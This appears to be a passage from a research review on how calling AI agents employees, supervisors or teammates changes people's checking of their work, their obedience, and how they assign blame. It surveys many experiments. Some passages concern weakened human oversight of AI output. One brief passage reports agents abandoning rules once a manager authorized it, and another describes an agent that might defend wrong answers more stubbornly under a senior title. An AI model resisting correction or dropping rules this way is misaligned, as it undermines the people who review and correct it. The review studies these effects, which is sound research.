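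In the human-employee group, Alex had also been on the team for six months and written the drafts without the manager's help, yet managers did not check Alex's work any less. So neither six months' service nor delegation reduces checking by itself. They could still matter for software, because a manager may assume that a program's faults have been fixed after six months of use, but not assume the same of a person. To separate the effect of the title from that of the track record, the researchers would need a fourth group reviewing the work of an unnamed tool that had produced the team's drafts for six months.

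Some managers also missed or forgot the description. When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89% of the AI-employee group. The researchers rightly kept everyone in the analysis, because dropping people based on their answers could have made the groups less comparable. But if a quarter of the tool group had the wrong author in mind, the effect of believing the label may be larger than the measured effect.

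Both ALEX-3 and Alex were direct reports, so the experiment did not test seniority. A manager is entitled to correct a subordinate's budget, but the effect could be larger or smaller if the AI agent were her peer or superior. The experiment measured checking and escalation, which are only part of challenging a colleague. Participants did not have to object to ALEX-3 directly or report its mistakes to someone who might mind.

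### Whether the extra reviews were unnecessary

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another review were "just kind of kicking it down the road". According to Heil, the latest version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect and suggests that a manager may feel safer asking for another review because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

The ticket rules suggest a kinder interpretation of the requests for review. A request gained a manager three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost her three otherwise. A manager who wanted tickets should therefore have asked only if she thought she had probably missed most of the errors. Managers who knew they had checked ALEX-3's work badly were right to ask for help.

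Wiles and colleagues counted this decision as right when managers asked after a poor review or declined after a good one. In companies that list AI agents on their org charts, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers who got it right from roughly 51% to 68%. By that standard, most of the additional requests were justified.

This doesn't show that the label made managers better judges of their own work. Average recall in this subgroup was 37% in the tool group and lower in the AI-employee group, so asking for another review was the right choice for most managers. Many would have been right even if they had asked for more reviews for no good reason. A companion measure based on managers' assessments of their own performance did not improve.

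Whether the final documents would have been worse depends on how many errors the second reviewer catches. Suppose the second reviewer finds 40% of the remaining errors, about the same share as a typical manager in the experiment. When the AI is labeled a tool, the first manager catches 37% of the errors and asks for help half the time, so together they catch 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 50%. When it is labeled an employee, the first manager catches 30% and asks for help 72% of the time, so together they catch 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.40, which is also about 50%. In this example, about the same number of errors get through under either label, but the employee label takes up more of a colleague's time.

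The 40% is an assumption, and it may be too generous. In Skitka's flight simulations, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. The org chart experiment stopped before any second review, so the researchers could not measure the quality of the finished documents.

### Where the 16% and 18% come from

The 16% in the March and July versions is the relative drop in F1 (0.069 divided by 0.44). F1 falls when managers raise false alarms as well as when they miss errors, so the figure isn't quite a count of missed errors. It also doesn't measure effort, since a manager could have worked just as hard and found less, although Krass describes it as a 16% reduction in "monitoring intensity".

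The 18% comes from *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article by members of the same team. According to BCG's summary, the article reported that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee. This probably refers to recall, which fell by 7.1 points. That drop is 19% of the tool group's raw average of 37%, or 18% of the 39% that the researchers' model implies. If the 18% does refer to recall, it doesn't conflict with the 16%, because the 18% is the better figure for errors missed and the 16% for overall accuracy.

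The more serious problem is that all of these figures apply only to managers whose companies list AI agents on their org charts. BCG's summary presents the 18% as the result of a study of more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention the subgroup, although the figure depends mainly on the scores of a little over 100 people. O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), also applies the 18% to participants in general, along with a 44% rise in requests for further review. That 44% is the subgroup's 22-point increase from a base of 50%. Across all managers, the measured change in F1 was close to zero.

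### Trust and job security

According to some accounts of the study, AI employees also damage trust and make people fear for their jobs. Rogelberg reports that participants in the AI-employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. Kropp and colleagues likewise list the erosion of "professional identity and trust" among the findings of a randomized experiment.

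The March draft doesn't support this. The experiment did measure worry about job security, and the label had no significant effect on it. About 21% of the tool group were worried, and the share in the AI-employee group differed by less than 1 percentage point.

Managers answered the questions about trust and professional identity in the earlier survey, before they had heard of ALEX-3. Those questions were about how their own companies talk about AI. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee tended to trust their company's use of AI less and worry more about their jobs, but they were also more optimistic and keener to adopt AI. Managers whose leaders described AI as a tool were keen to adopt it and less worried.

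According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the org chart was a good way to make people feel easy to replace. That may well be true, but another plausible explanation for the correlations is that companies that call their AI an employee may also be planning to replace staff with it, which would give managers reason to worry whatever the software was called.

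## Other experiments on labels and on who takes the blame

Wiles and colleagues found that the AI-employee label had no clear effect on managers in general but a sizable effect on a small group of them. Older experiments give some idea of what to expect from a label, but most measured agreement, politeness or ratings, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a manager would let a wrong invoice through.

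### A computer on the blue team

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 college students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a compass and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments about every item with a computer and ranked the items again.

The researchers varied the team labels and the evaluation separately. They told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the blue computer, and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a green computer. They also told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

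The computer's ranking depended entirely on the student's. For example, if a student put an item second, the computer put it fifth. Every student's initial ranking was therefore equally far from the computer's, and the researchers measured conformity by how close the student's final ranking came to it.

The team label had no detectable effect on conformity or on any of the six attitudes measured, but sharing an evaluation with the computer affected all seven outcomes. Students who shared one moved closer to the computer's ranking than other students did, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations based on the paper's test statistics. They also thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, although every student got the same information.

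Nass and colleagues found no effect of the team label, which resembles the result for Wiles and colleagues' full sample, but the evidence is weak. Nass and colleagues argued that their experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect. However, with only 28 students on each side of the comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on conformity extends about half a standard deviation either way, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

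Some later accounts still attribute the effect to the label. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers research on animated helpers, reports that people cooperate more with a computer when they share a team color with it. If that refers to the 1996 experiment, it attributes to the color an effect that the shared evaluation produced.

The shared evaluation may matter more to employers than the label, because a company may judge a manager and her department's AI agent by the same numbers, whatever it calls the agent. In the simple model of checking, a manager with more at stake should check more, but the students with a shared evaluation followed the computer more. Perhaps they thought it would reward agreement. The computer's ranking was also a reshuffled version of the student's own, so students who moved toward it hadn't necessarily missed an error.

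### Politeness toward computers

People who are polite to software might hold back criticism of it. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, had a computer teach people some facts, test them, and display messages praising its own performance. Participants then rated the computer, either on that same computer, on an identical one, or on paper.

People rated a computer more highly when they gave their ratings on that same computer, much as they might be kinder to a teacher who asks for feedback in person. This happened in a study of 30 people who used a text-based computer, and again in a study of 30 people whose computers spoke.

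Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version of the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands and did not reproduce the result. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines. In the original experiment, people rated the computer 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on another one. In Heyselaar's version, they rated it 5.7 in both cases.

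Heyselaar suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new. That may be right, but the original result could also have been a fluke, since the comparison had about ten people in each group. Heyselaar also mentions that people today may assume all computers are connected, in which case the participants may have been polite on both machines. Both new scores are close to the polite score from the 1990s, which fits this idea, but scores collected 30 years apart are hard to compare.

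The 2026 paper *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat language models socially because the models are newer than desktop computers and can hold a conversation. It doesn't repeat the politeness test, and no one seems to have published a version of that test with a language model.

Some related experiments used systems closer to modern AI agents. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with an animated character called Max, and how kindly they rated Max depended on how the researchers asked them. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a human conversational style. The style still made people feel more as if they were dealing with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019.

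People may also become less polite to software the longer they use it. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable each time. If they also became less polite, politeness would not explain well why an employee doesn't challenge an agent she has worked with for months. But none of these experiments involved asking people to correct a mistake, and people can be curt with software and still accept its answers.

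### Toddlers, professionals and job titles

Many titles also suggest a level of skill. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told each of four groups that a travel chatbot was "modeled after" a trained professional, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. A fifth group read no description. All 140 participants, recruited online, then used the bot to plan a vacation.

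One of five customer-support workers played the bot, without knowing which description the participant had read. Any difference in the ratings should therefore come from the description, not the service.

Before using the bot, people expected it to be more usable if its description suggested high skill (3.10 out of 5, against 2.41 for low skill). After using it, people rated the bots described as low-skill more usable (4.02, against 3.58 for high skill). They were also more willing to keep using those bots (4.25 against 3.42).

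In a second study, of 120 people, the toddler bot did best, and four versions described as more skilled did not differ significantly from one another. But when Khadpe and colleagues showed the descriptions to another 80 people who never used the bot, they were much more eager to try the skilled versions. An impressive title may therefore make people more eager to try an AI agent but more disappointed when they work with it.

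The change in expectations supports the idea that a title can make a reviewer expect fewer errors from an agent. The effect didn't last in this experiment because everyone saw the bot's answers and could judge them. A manager who trusts a "senior analyst" enough to sign its work without reading it would not learn that her expectations were too high.

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a supposedly skilled system. Their experiment doesn't show this directly, since they planted no errors and the human operators did the job well. The conversations lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, and the kinds of words people used did not differ significantly between descriptions of the system.

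Warmer descriptions did lead people to type more to the bots, an average of 101 words compared with 82 for the other bots, and seemed to lead them to ask more questions. The questions were about things like checked luggage and hotel amenities, so they are weak evidence that a friendly title would make anyone challenge an answer.

To test whether a title such as "expert", "senior" or "assistant" makes people accept wrong output, researchers would have to change only the title, plant errors, and count how many people miss. Khadpe and colleagues did only the first of these. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) tested a different label. It found that AI-written messages made people feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, but only when the partner was labelled as human. Labels can clearly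 change how people feel about a text, but feeling close to its supposed author is very different from missing an error in a budget.

### How an AI's behavior affects its apparent rank

People may also work out an AI agent's rank from how it behaves. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people four short videos of a team meeting. A loudspeaker on the table, called TAI, played the part of an AI system. It gave either good or poor suggestions, and did so either unprompted or only when asked.

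Half of the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as the team lead. The other half reported to a supervisor and answered as team members. All of them rated, from 1 to 7, how much TAI seemed like a superior, a subordinate and a teammate, and how accountable the lead seemed. The table averages the two groups.

| TAI's behavior | Superior | Subordinate | Teammate | Lead's accountability |
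|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions, when asked | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Poor suggestions, unprompted | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Good suggestions, when asked | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Good suggestions, unprompted | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

TAI had the same name and introduction in all four videos, but its apparent rank changed with its behavior. It seemed most like a teammate when it was competent and waited to be asked, and like a boss only when it was competent and forward. One participant said of the forward version that "it was almost like there was no way I could say anything different". An employer could call an agent a direct report and still find that staff treat it as a superior because it keeps speaking up before they ask.

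This result is less clear than it looks because the team lead's behavior in the scripts changed along with TAI's. When TAI was competent and forward, it interrupted the lead, who replied with lines such as "I was just about to say the same thing!" and accepted every suggestion. When TAI gave poor advice, the lead corrected it. Viewers may therefore have judged TAI's rank partly by how meekly the lead behaved, and the lower accountability score may have the same cause. The study also can't show whether behavior matters more or less than a title, because the title never varied.

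### Who takes the blame when the partner is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that people take more responsibility for a mistake when they share the work with an AI than when they share it with a person. The paper covers four online studies with 1,801 people in total.

In each study, participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. An internal investigation found that the team had made a serious mistake or, in one version, a minor filing error. The story did not indicate which member had caused it. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much of the responsibility they assigned to the human member, who was either themselves or another employee.

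| Study and person judged | Mistake | AI partner | Human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: self | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: other employee | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: other employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: self | Loans clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: other employee | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
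| 4: self | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper's summary table lists the largest gap, from a study of 602 people, as 14.2 points. But the averages in the text give a gap of 13.2 points, which also fits the overall effect the paper reports for that study.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human responsible because they see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In Study 2, participants also used a similar slider to rate how much autonomy each team member had. The human scored about 71 beside an AI and about 53 beside another person. The researchers calculate that this difference accounts for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point overall rise in responsibility.

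That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen an autonomy score to fit that judgment.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. People did not feel significantly more threat to their self-worth with an AI partner. They rated the AI as having less of a mind than a human colleague (about 3.6 out of 7, against 4.8), but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided the responsibility. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep responsibility because they think software has no mind, at least when they judge a shared mistake.

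The effect appeared in all four studies, but the researchers did not preregister any of them and used loan processing every time. The slider also let participants blame only the human or the software. Participants who thought it silly to blame software could only move the slider toward the human, even if they would rather have blamed the bank or the company that sold it the system.

Answers also varied widely around the average. In the story about falsified finances, they were about twice as spread out with an AI partner as with a human one. In Study 1, people were less inclined to blame an AI partner than a human one, but those with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

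### How this fits with blaming an AI employee

These results and those of the org chart experiment can both be true of the same person, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the org chart experiment, some managers moved responsibility from themselves to the AI when its label changed from tool to employee. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner. Suppose a manager would accept 60% of the responsibility for a mistake made with a tool, 50% with an AI teammate and 40% with a human colleague. Her share would fall if the AI teammate replaced the tool and rise if it replaced the human colleague.

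This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Wiles and colleagues also included a human for comparison. In companies with agents on their charts, managers kept more of the responsibility for drafts by Alex, the human employee, than for drafts by ALEX-3. Nyilasy and colleagues found the opposite.

Rank is a plausible reason for the difference. Managers expect to answer for their subordinates' mistakes, and Alex was a subordinate, whereas the bank employees were partners, who can take the blame for their own work. The managers could also assign responsibility to their team or their leadership, which the slider didn't allow. The subgroup result may also be partly noise. An experiment could test whether rank matters by describing both the AI and the human as peers in some versions and as subordinates in others.

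Nyilasy and colleagues also asked about responsibility only after an investigation had found the mistake, and they gave their participants no work to check, so their results can't show that people would check an AI partner's work more carefully.

These experiments suggest that when a manager believes an error was mostly the software's fault, her colleagues and the auditors may hold her more responsible than she holds herself. In Study 4, participants gave an employee called Jo 64 points of responsibility for a mistake made with an AI, while participants who imagined themselves in Jo's position gave themselves 56.

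Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether this effect reverses when an AI has broad delegated authority or when the human has to follow a set procedure. It might, since viewers of the meeting videos thought the team lead was least accountable when TAI was competent and took over the conversation.

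## Experiments that give a machine authority over people

Viewers of the meeting videos by Ghosh and colleagues sometimes saw the AI system as a superior, although nobody had given it a rank. Other researchers have told people that a robot or an AI system was their supervisor. Most of them compared the machine with a human supervisor. That comparison can show whether people obey a machine less than a person, but not whether the rank made a difference, because the machine's rank never changed.

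### A robot as subordinate, peer or supervisor

In an early experiment, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) varied the machine's rank. For *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, they asked 292 students to spend about 20 minutes collecting parts from drawers with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. The man who played the human Chip also steered both robots and spoke for them from another room. Written instructions told each student that Chip was their subordinate, peer or supervisor.

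The researchers built five problems into the task. In one, the list required 12 bright green connectors but the drawer held only 11. They measured reliance by how often students consulted Chip about such problems when Chip knew more than they did. Afterwards they gave every pair the same invented scores, from 72% to 100%, so that everyone had some failure to explain. The table shows the results for the two robots combined.

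| Robot's rank | Reliance (out of 5) | Student's own responsibility (out of 7) | Credit given to robot (out of 7) | Blame put on robot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

Hinds and colleagues expected students to rely more on a robot supervisor and feel less responsible, but neither difference was significant. Students did give the robot supervisor less credit and more blame. They also blamed human supervisors a little more than human peers (3.50 against 3.12), so their feelings about bosses in general may explain part of this.

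The result for reliance is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter. Average reliance was already 4.58 out of 5, so a supervisor label had little room to increase it. Students also had good reason to ask whoever knew where the parts were, whatever their rank. Chip had no power over the students and no chance to show unusual skill. Hinds and colleagues warn that a partner who knew much more than the student might have had a different effect. In one of the planted problems, Chip sent the student to the wrong drawer. Someone reviewing an AI employee's work faces a similar situation, but the researchers did not report separately how students handled this problem.

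The robot's appearance had a clearer effect. Students felt less responsible with the robot that had a face and clothes (4.64) than with the metal one (5.02), and the gap was widest when the robot was a subordinate (4.62 against 5.24). This fits the idea that making a tool more like a person reduces the responsibility people feel, and an AI employee such as ALEX-3 is also a subordinate with some human features. But how responsible students felt was almost unrelated to how much they relied on their partner (correlation −0.06), so asking people how responsible they feel may be a poor way to predict what they will do.

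### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

In four online experiments with 1,701 people, researchers tested whether people follow an unethical instruction less readily when it comes from an AI supervisor. In the first, participants imagined being a human resources officer at a company that had to cut pay. They proposed a cut of between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie, an assistant and single parent of a two-year-old. Their supervisor then told them to cut Jamie's pay by $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably miss more work than other employees. Participants then made a final decision.

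Half of the participants had a human supervisor, a senior specialist called Alex Davie, and the rest had an AI program called CompNet. Participants saw an organizational chart with the supervisor above them and read in the instructions that the supervisor controlled their performance reviews, promotions and raises.

The researchers measured how far people moved toward the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (supervisor's figure − first choice)

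A score of 0 means that the participant ignored the instruction, and 1 means that she followed it completely. People averaged 0.31 with the human supervisor, Alex Davie, and 0.24 with CompNet. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 and then moved by the average amount would end up at about $1,980 with Davie and $1,760 with CompNet. On average, people partly followed both supervisors' instructions, and the difference is real but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

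The researchers also looked at who showed the largest gap. People who said they generally obey leaders without question followed the AI much less than they followed the human, so habits of obedience don't seem to transfer automatically to a machine with the same title. The analysis was exploratory and tested 11 traits, so the finding needs repeating.

The fourth experiment replaced imaginary pay cuts with a bonus that participants believed was real. Each of the 320 participants recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner who was about to do a concentration task. The supervisor then advised a bonus of only 8 cents, saying that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted. Adherence was 0.40 with a human supervisor and 0.29 with an AI. For someone who first recommended 50 cents, that would mean a final bonus of about 33 cents with the human supervisor and 38 cents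 with the AI.

The researchers preregistered this experiment, and its result matches the earlier ones. One flaw is that the human supervisor cited previous experience while the AI cited data, so their reasons differed slightly.

### Whether a more humanlike supervisor gets more obedience

The researchers thought people resisted CompNet because they saw less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, people rated CompNet much lower than Alex Davie on these abilities, and those who rated their supervisor higher complied more.

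The second experiment tested this by comparing two versions of the AI. One group had CompNet, which had a robotic voice and no ability to experience emotions. The other had Alex Davie, which had a humanlike voice and more computing power and was described as having emotions. People saw more of a mind in Alex Davie (3.29, against 2.47), but adherence was 0.27 in both groups, compared with 0.37 for a human supervisor.

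This comparison is the most useful of the four experiments for an employer deciding how to present an AI agent, because both groups dealt with an AI of the same rank. The name, voice and supposed emotions together made no detectable difference. Judging by the size of the experiment and the spread of the answers, an increase of more than about 0.07 is unlikely.

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the description of the human supervisor instead. Adherence was 0.42 when the description said that Alex Davie was compassionate and good at planning, and 0.26 when it said that Alex struggled with both. Adherence to the AI was again 0.27. The researchers take this as support for their explanation, but a boss who lacks compassion and can't plan also sounds like a bad boss, and people may have ignored the instruction for that reason, without thinking about Alex's mind.

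### Requests to do good, and the fear of being judged

People also seem to resist an AI supervisor that asks them to do something admirable, according to Xu, Zhao and Yu's *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (2025). They ran six experiments and recruited 1,642 people, including those in pilot studies. The detailed figures below come from their 2024 preprint, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*.

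Xu and colleagues asked participants to imagine working for a company whose supervisor suggested a good deed, such as volunteering for 416 hours a year or giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a colleague in trouble. They used the same adherence formula. When the supervisor recommended walking 14,000 steps a day for charity, adherence was 0.64 with a human supervisor and 0.45 with an AI. For one of the donations, it was 0.72 with a human and 0.47 with an AI.

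Their explanation is evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged badly. People with an AI supervisor reported slightly less of it than people with a human supervisor (3.83 against 4.25 out of 7). But in the experiment where the researchers first measured this worry, it accounted for only about 0.04 of the 0.35 gap in adherence, so it seems to be a small part of the explanation.

Another experiment directly manipulated participants' worry about being evaluated. Some of the 272 participants read that their supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including a donation for earthquake relief, and write a report on them. Others read that the supervisor would ignore the donation. Adherence averaged 0.61 when the donation would be evaluated and 0.26 when it would be ignored. Participants still adhered more to the human supervisor than to the AI when the donation would be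 evaluated (0.72 against 0.50), but the difference was not significant when it would be ignored.

So the supervisor's power to act on the answer mattered more than whether the supervisor was human. Calling an agent a manager but giving it no say over anyone's record changes much less than having unnamed software write performance reports.

Fear of objecting can also stop people from checking. In the simple model of checking, suppose that objecting to the agent costs the employee an amount k, such as the risk of a bad review. She pays it only when she finds an error, so she checks when

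s × p × q × L − p × q × k > c

With the earlier illustrative numbers and half of the responsibility, checking is worth 5 to her and costs 4.5. If objecting costs her 10 (k = 10) and she has a one-in-ten chance of finding an error, checking is worth only 4 to her, so she stops. She would still object to an error she happened to see, because her half of the loss is 50 and objecting costs 10.

Xu and colleagues also found that people complied more with a more humanlike AI, which conflicts with the results of the pay-cut experiments. The compliance score was 0.72 for the human supervisor, 0.62 for an AI called Archie that introduced itself in the first person, and 0.42 for an algorithm called CyBer that the instructions referred to as "it".

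The kind of request might explain the conflict. A friendly introduction may help when the request is pleasant but not when the request is to penalize a single parent. The participants also came from different online panels. The estimated difference between Archie and CyBer is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35. It is too early to say that giving an agent a human name makes people obey it.

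Xu and colleagues also report that the gap between human and AI supervisors disappears among people who tend to see human traits in objects, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. The estimated gap was 0.30 for people who rarely see human traits in objects and 0.19 for people who often do. The smaller gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ.

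### Robots that urge people to keep going

A scenario can't show how long people would put up with a machine that is in the room with them. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had people practice finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images with a coach called Alex. Participants could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practicing, in wording adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The fourth time, the coach said that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue.

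The researchers measured how long people kept practicing between their first request to stop and their fifth, which ended the task. In a study of 60 civilians, people continued for about 22 minutes with a human coach and about 10 with either of two small robots, one humanoid and the other a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. In a study of 91 US Air Force cadets, they continued for about 28 minutes with the human coach and between 8 and 11 with each of three robots. One of the robots was about six feet tall, but the cadets did not obey it for longer than the others.

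The cadets' organization depends on following orders, yet they obeyed the robots for about as long as the civilians did. The human coach in that study was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the academy's participant pool were in their first year, so she had some real seniority over most of them. The robots had only the role the experimenter gave them. That may be why the gap between human and robot was larger among cadets, though Haring and colleagues did not test this explanation.

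It is also hard to tell how much of the 8 to 11 minutes of practice was due to the robots' authority, because no group practiced without a coach. Some of that time may have come from people's own wish to do well or from the experimenter's instructions. But the screen kept showing invented scores just above the pass mark, so people who went on practicing were following the coach despite evidence that they were ready.

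Some participants talked back to the robot, "sometimes in strong language", when they thought nobody was watching. Haring and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cormier and colleagues in which people protested sooner and more often against a robot's commands than against a human's. In another, by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, people kept renaming computer files by hand at a small robot's request after saying they wanted to stop. People seem to find it easier to argue with a machine than with a person, but some still obey after objecting.

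### Mistakes by a capable AI manager

In every experiment except the parts depot, the participants already knew everything they needed to object. Anyone can see that penalizing a single parent is unfair, or feel that a task has become tedious. An employee who reviews an AI agent's budget has to find the mistake first. She may also have good reason to think that the agent knows more than she does, while few people would think that of a machine converted from a vacuum cleaner.

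*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents and people on simulated office work, gives an idea of how much has changed. People passed 69% of the technical checks and the agents averaged 95% on the same checks, even though the people had an AI assistant on about two-thirds of the workdays. On checks of discretion and fairness, people and agents scored almost the same (56% and 57%). Whether people resist an AI's unethical instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether they will question its arithmetic, which is usually right.

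Recent experiments with AI managers come closer to real work but still don't measure whether people catch errors. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) used working AI systems that scored workers' performance and set their pay. The main system scored workers lower than they scored themselves and paid them 40% less than human managers did. Workers' sense of fairness depended less on the difference between the manager's score and their own under the AI than under human managers.

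This result suggests the opposite of the pay-cut experiments. If a harsh score seems less unfair when it comes from a machine, people may be less likely to dispute it, even though they would refuse the same machine's order to harm somebody else. But the experiment measured feelings about fairness, and a worker can still appeal a score that seems fair enough.

In one of the two experiments in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026), 1,157 people played an online puzzle game, after which an AI manager supposedly chose the best player for a bonus. The choice was actually random. Players who missed the bonus thought the manager was fairer and more trustworthy if they had read that it was a strong problem solver than if they had read that it struggled with complex problems.

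The description explained only about 1% to 2% of the differences in these ratings, and players could not discover that the choice was random. Still, a flattering description made people slightly more accepting of a random decision, and a senior title might do the same. Outside the laboratory, workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said the output of AI systems that manage work carried "a presumption of correctness".

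The closest thing to a count of errors under an AI boss comes from an X-ray research facility. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with several AI agents, including a "Team Lead". Over three experiments, the Team Lead introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own.

In two of the three experiments, the human and the Team Lead corrected similar shares of other members' mistakes. In the remaining one, the human's corrections of other members made up only 8% of all corrections, compared with 25% for the Team Lead's. The human caught 12% of the other AI agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The Team Lead also caught human mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

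These figures show that a person can keep correcting a team led by an AI. They don't show how the AI's title affected those corrections, because the researchers didn't run the same team with a human lead or with the AI under a less senior title. A person's low share of the corrections isn't necessarily a sign of deference, since the other agents may have found the errors first. The count also leaves out errors that the whole team missed.

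None of these experiments planted errors in a capable agent's work and changed only its rank.

### How a title can change the agent

Wiles and colleagues gave every manager the same documents, so the title could affect only the human reader. In a real company, the title may also appear in the agent's instructions, where it could change what the agent does.

Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), tested this with pairs of language models. Each model rated how positive a movie review was, saw its partner's rating, and could then revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring when it moved toward its partner's rating. Model A was always GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. Model B was either another copy of it or the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

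| Model B | Labels | A deferred | B deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Copy of A | A senior, B junior | 24% | 59% |
| Older model | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Older model | A senior, B junior | 37% | 78% |
| Older model | A junior, B senior | 77% | 74% |

Labeling one copy of a model "senior expert and team leader" and another copy "junior trainee" created a gap of 35 percentage points between them, as the senior label made a model less willing to defer and the junior label made it more willing. When Model A was paired with the older model, giving Model A the senior label halved how often it deferred, but giving the older model that label instead had almost no effect on the older model.

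Barkett concludes that differences in capability affect deference more than status does. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Two copies of one model probably give the same rating fairly often, which leaves nothing to defer to, while different models disagree more. That would explain why Model A deferred far more to a weaker partner than to its own copy, a result that capability does not easily account for.

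The wording of the instructions also mattered. In a pilot study, Barkett described only each model's credentials and expertise, and the gap was 6 points and not significant. The large gap appeared when the instructions assigned the roles and stated whose judgment took precedence. Adding "senior analyst" to an agent's profile may therefore change little, but telling the agent that its judgment takes precedence may make it harder to persuade. Newer models could respond differently, since the two tested here are far weaker than the agents companies now use.

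Barkett's models deferred only to each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a senior title makes an agent yield less to a human. Agents do respond strongly to human rank. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that when a manager authorized breaking a rule, compliance with it collapsed in every model tested. Agents might therefore yield to a human reviewer whatever their own title, but the researchers did not vary the agents' titles, and nobody else seems to have published a test that does.

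Such a test would need a person to object to the agent's answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, while only the agent's title changed. Counting how often the agent backs down would not be enough, because an agent that drops a correct figure as soon as someone questions it is not useful. The harmful result would be that the agent defends its wrong answers more stubbornly when it has a senior title. An employee who found an error would then have to argue for the correction, which makes objecting harder even if the title doesn't intimidate her.

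## Following machine advice, from one system and from several

People defer a good deal to software that has no name or job title. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's drafts missed about six in ten errors. Any effect of calling the tool an employee would be in addition to that deference.

### How researchers measure deference

Much of the evidence on advice comes from what psychologists call the judge-advisor design. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate. One common measure of how far she moved is the weight of advice:

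weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a finance manager expects next year's legal costs to be $200,000. An AI system predicts $300,000, and she changes her figure to $240,000. She moved $40,000 out of a possible $100,000, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The score would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. The adherence score in the experiments on AI supervisors used the same formula, with an instruction in place of the advice.

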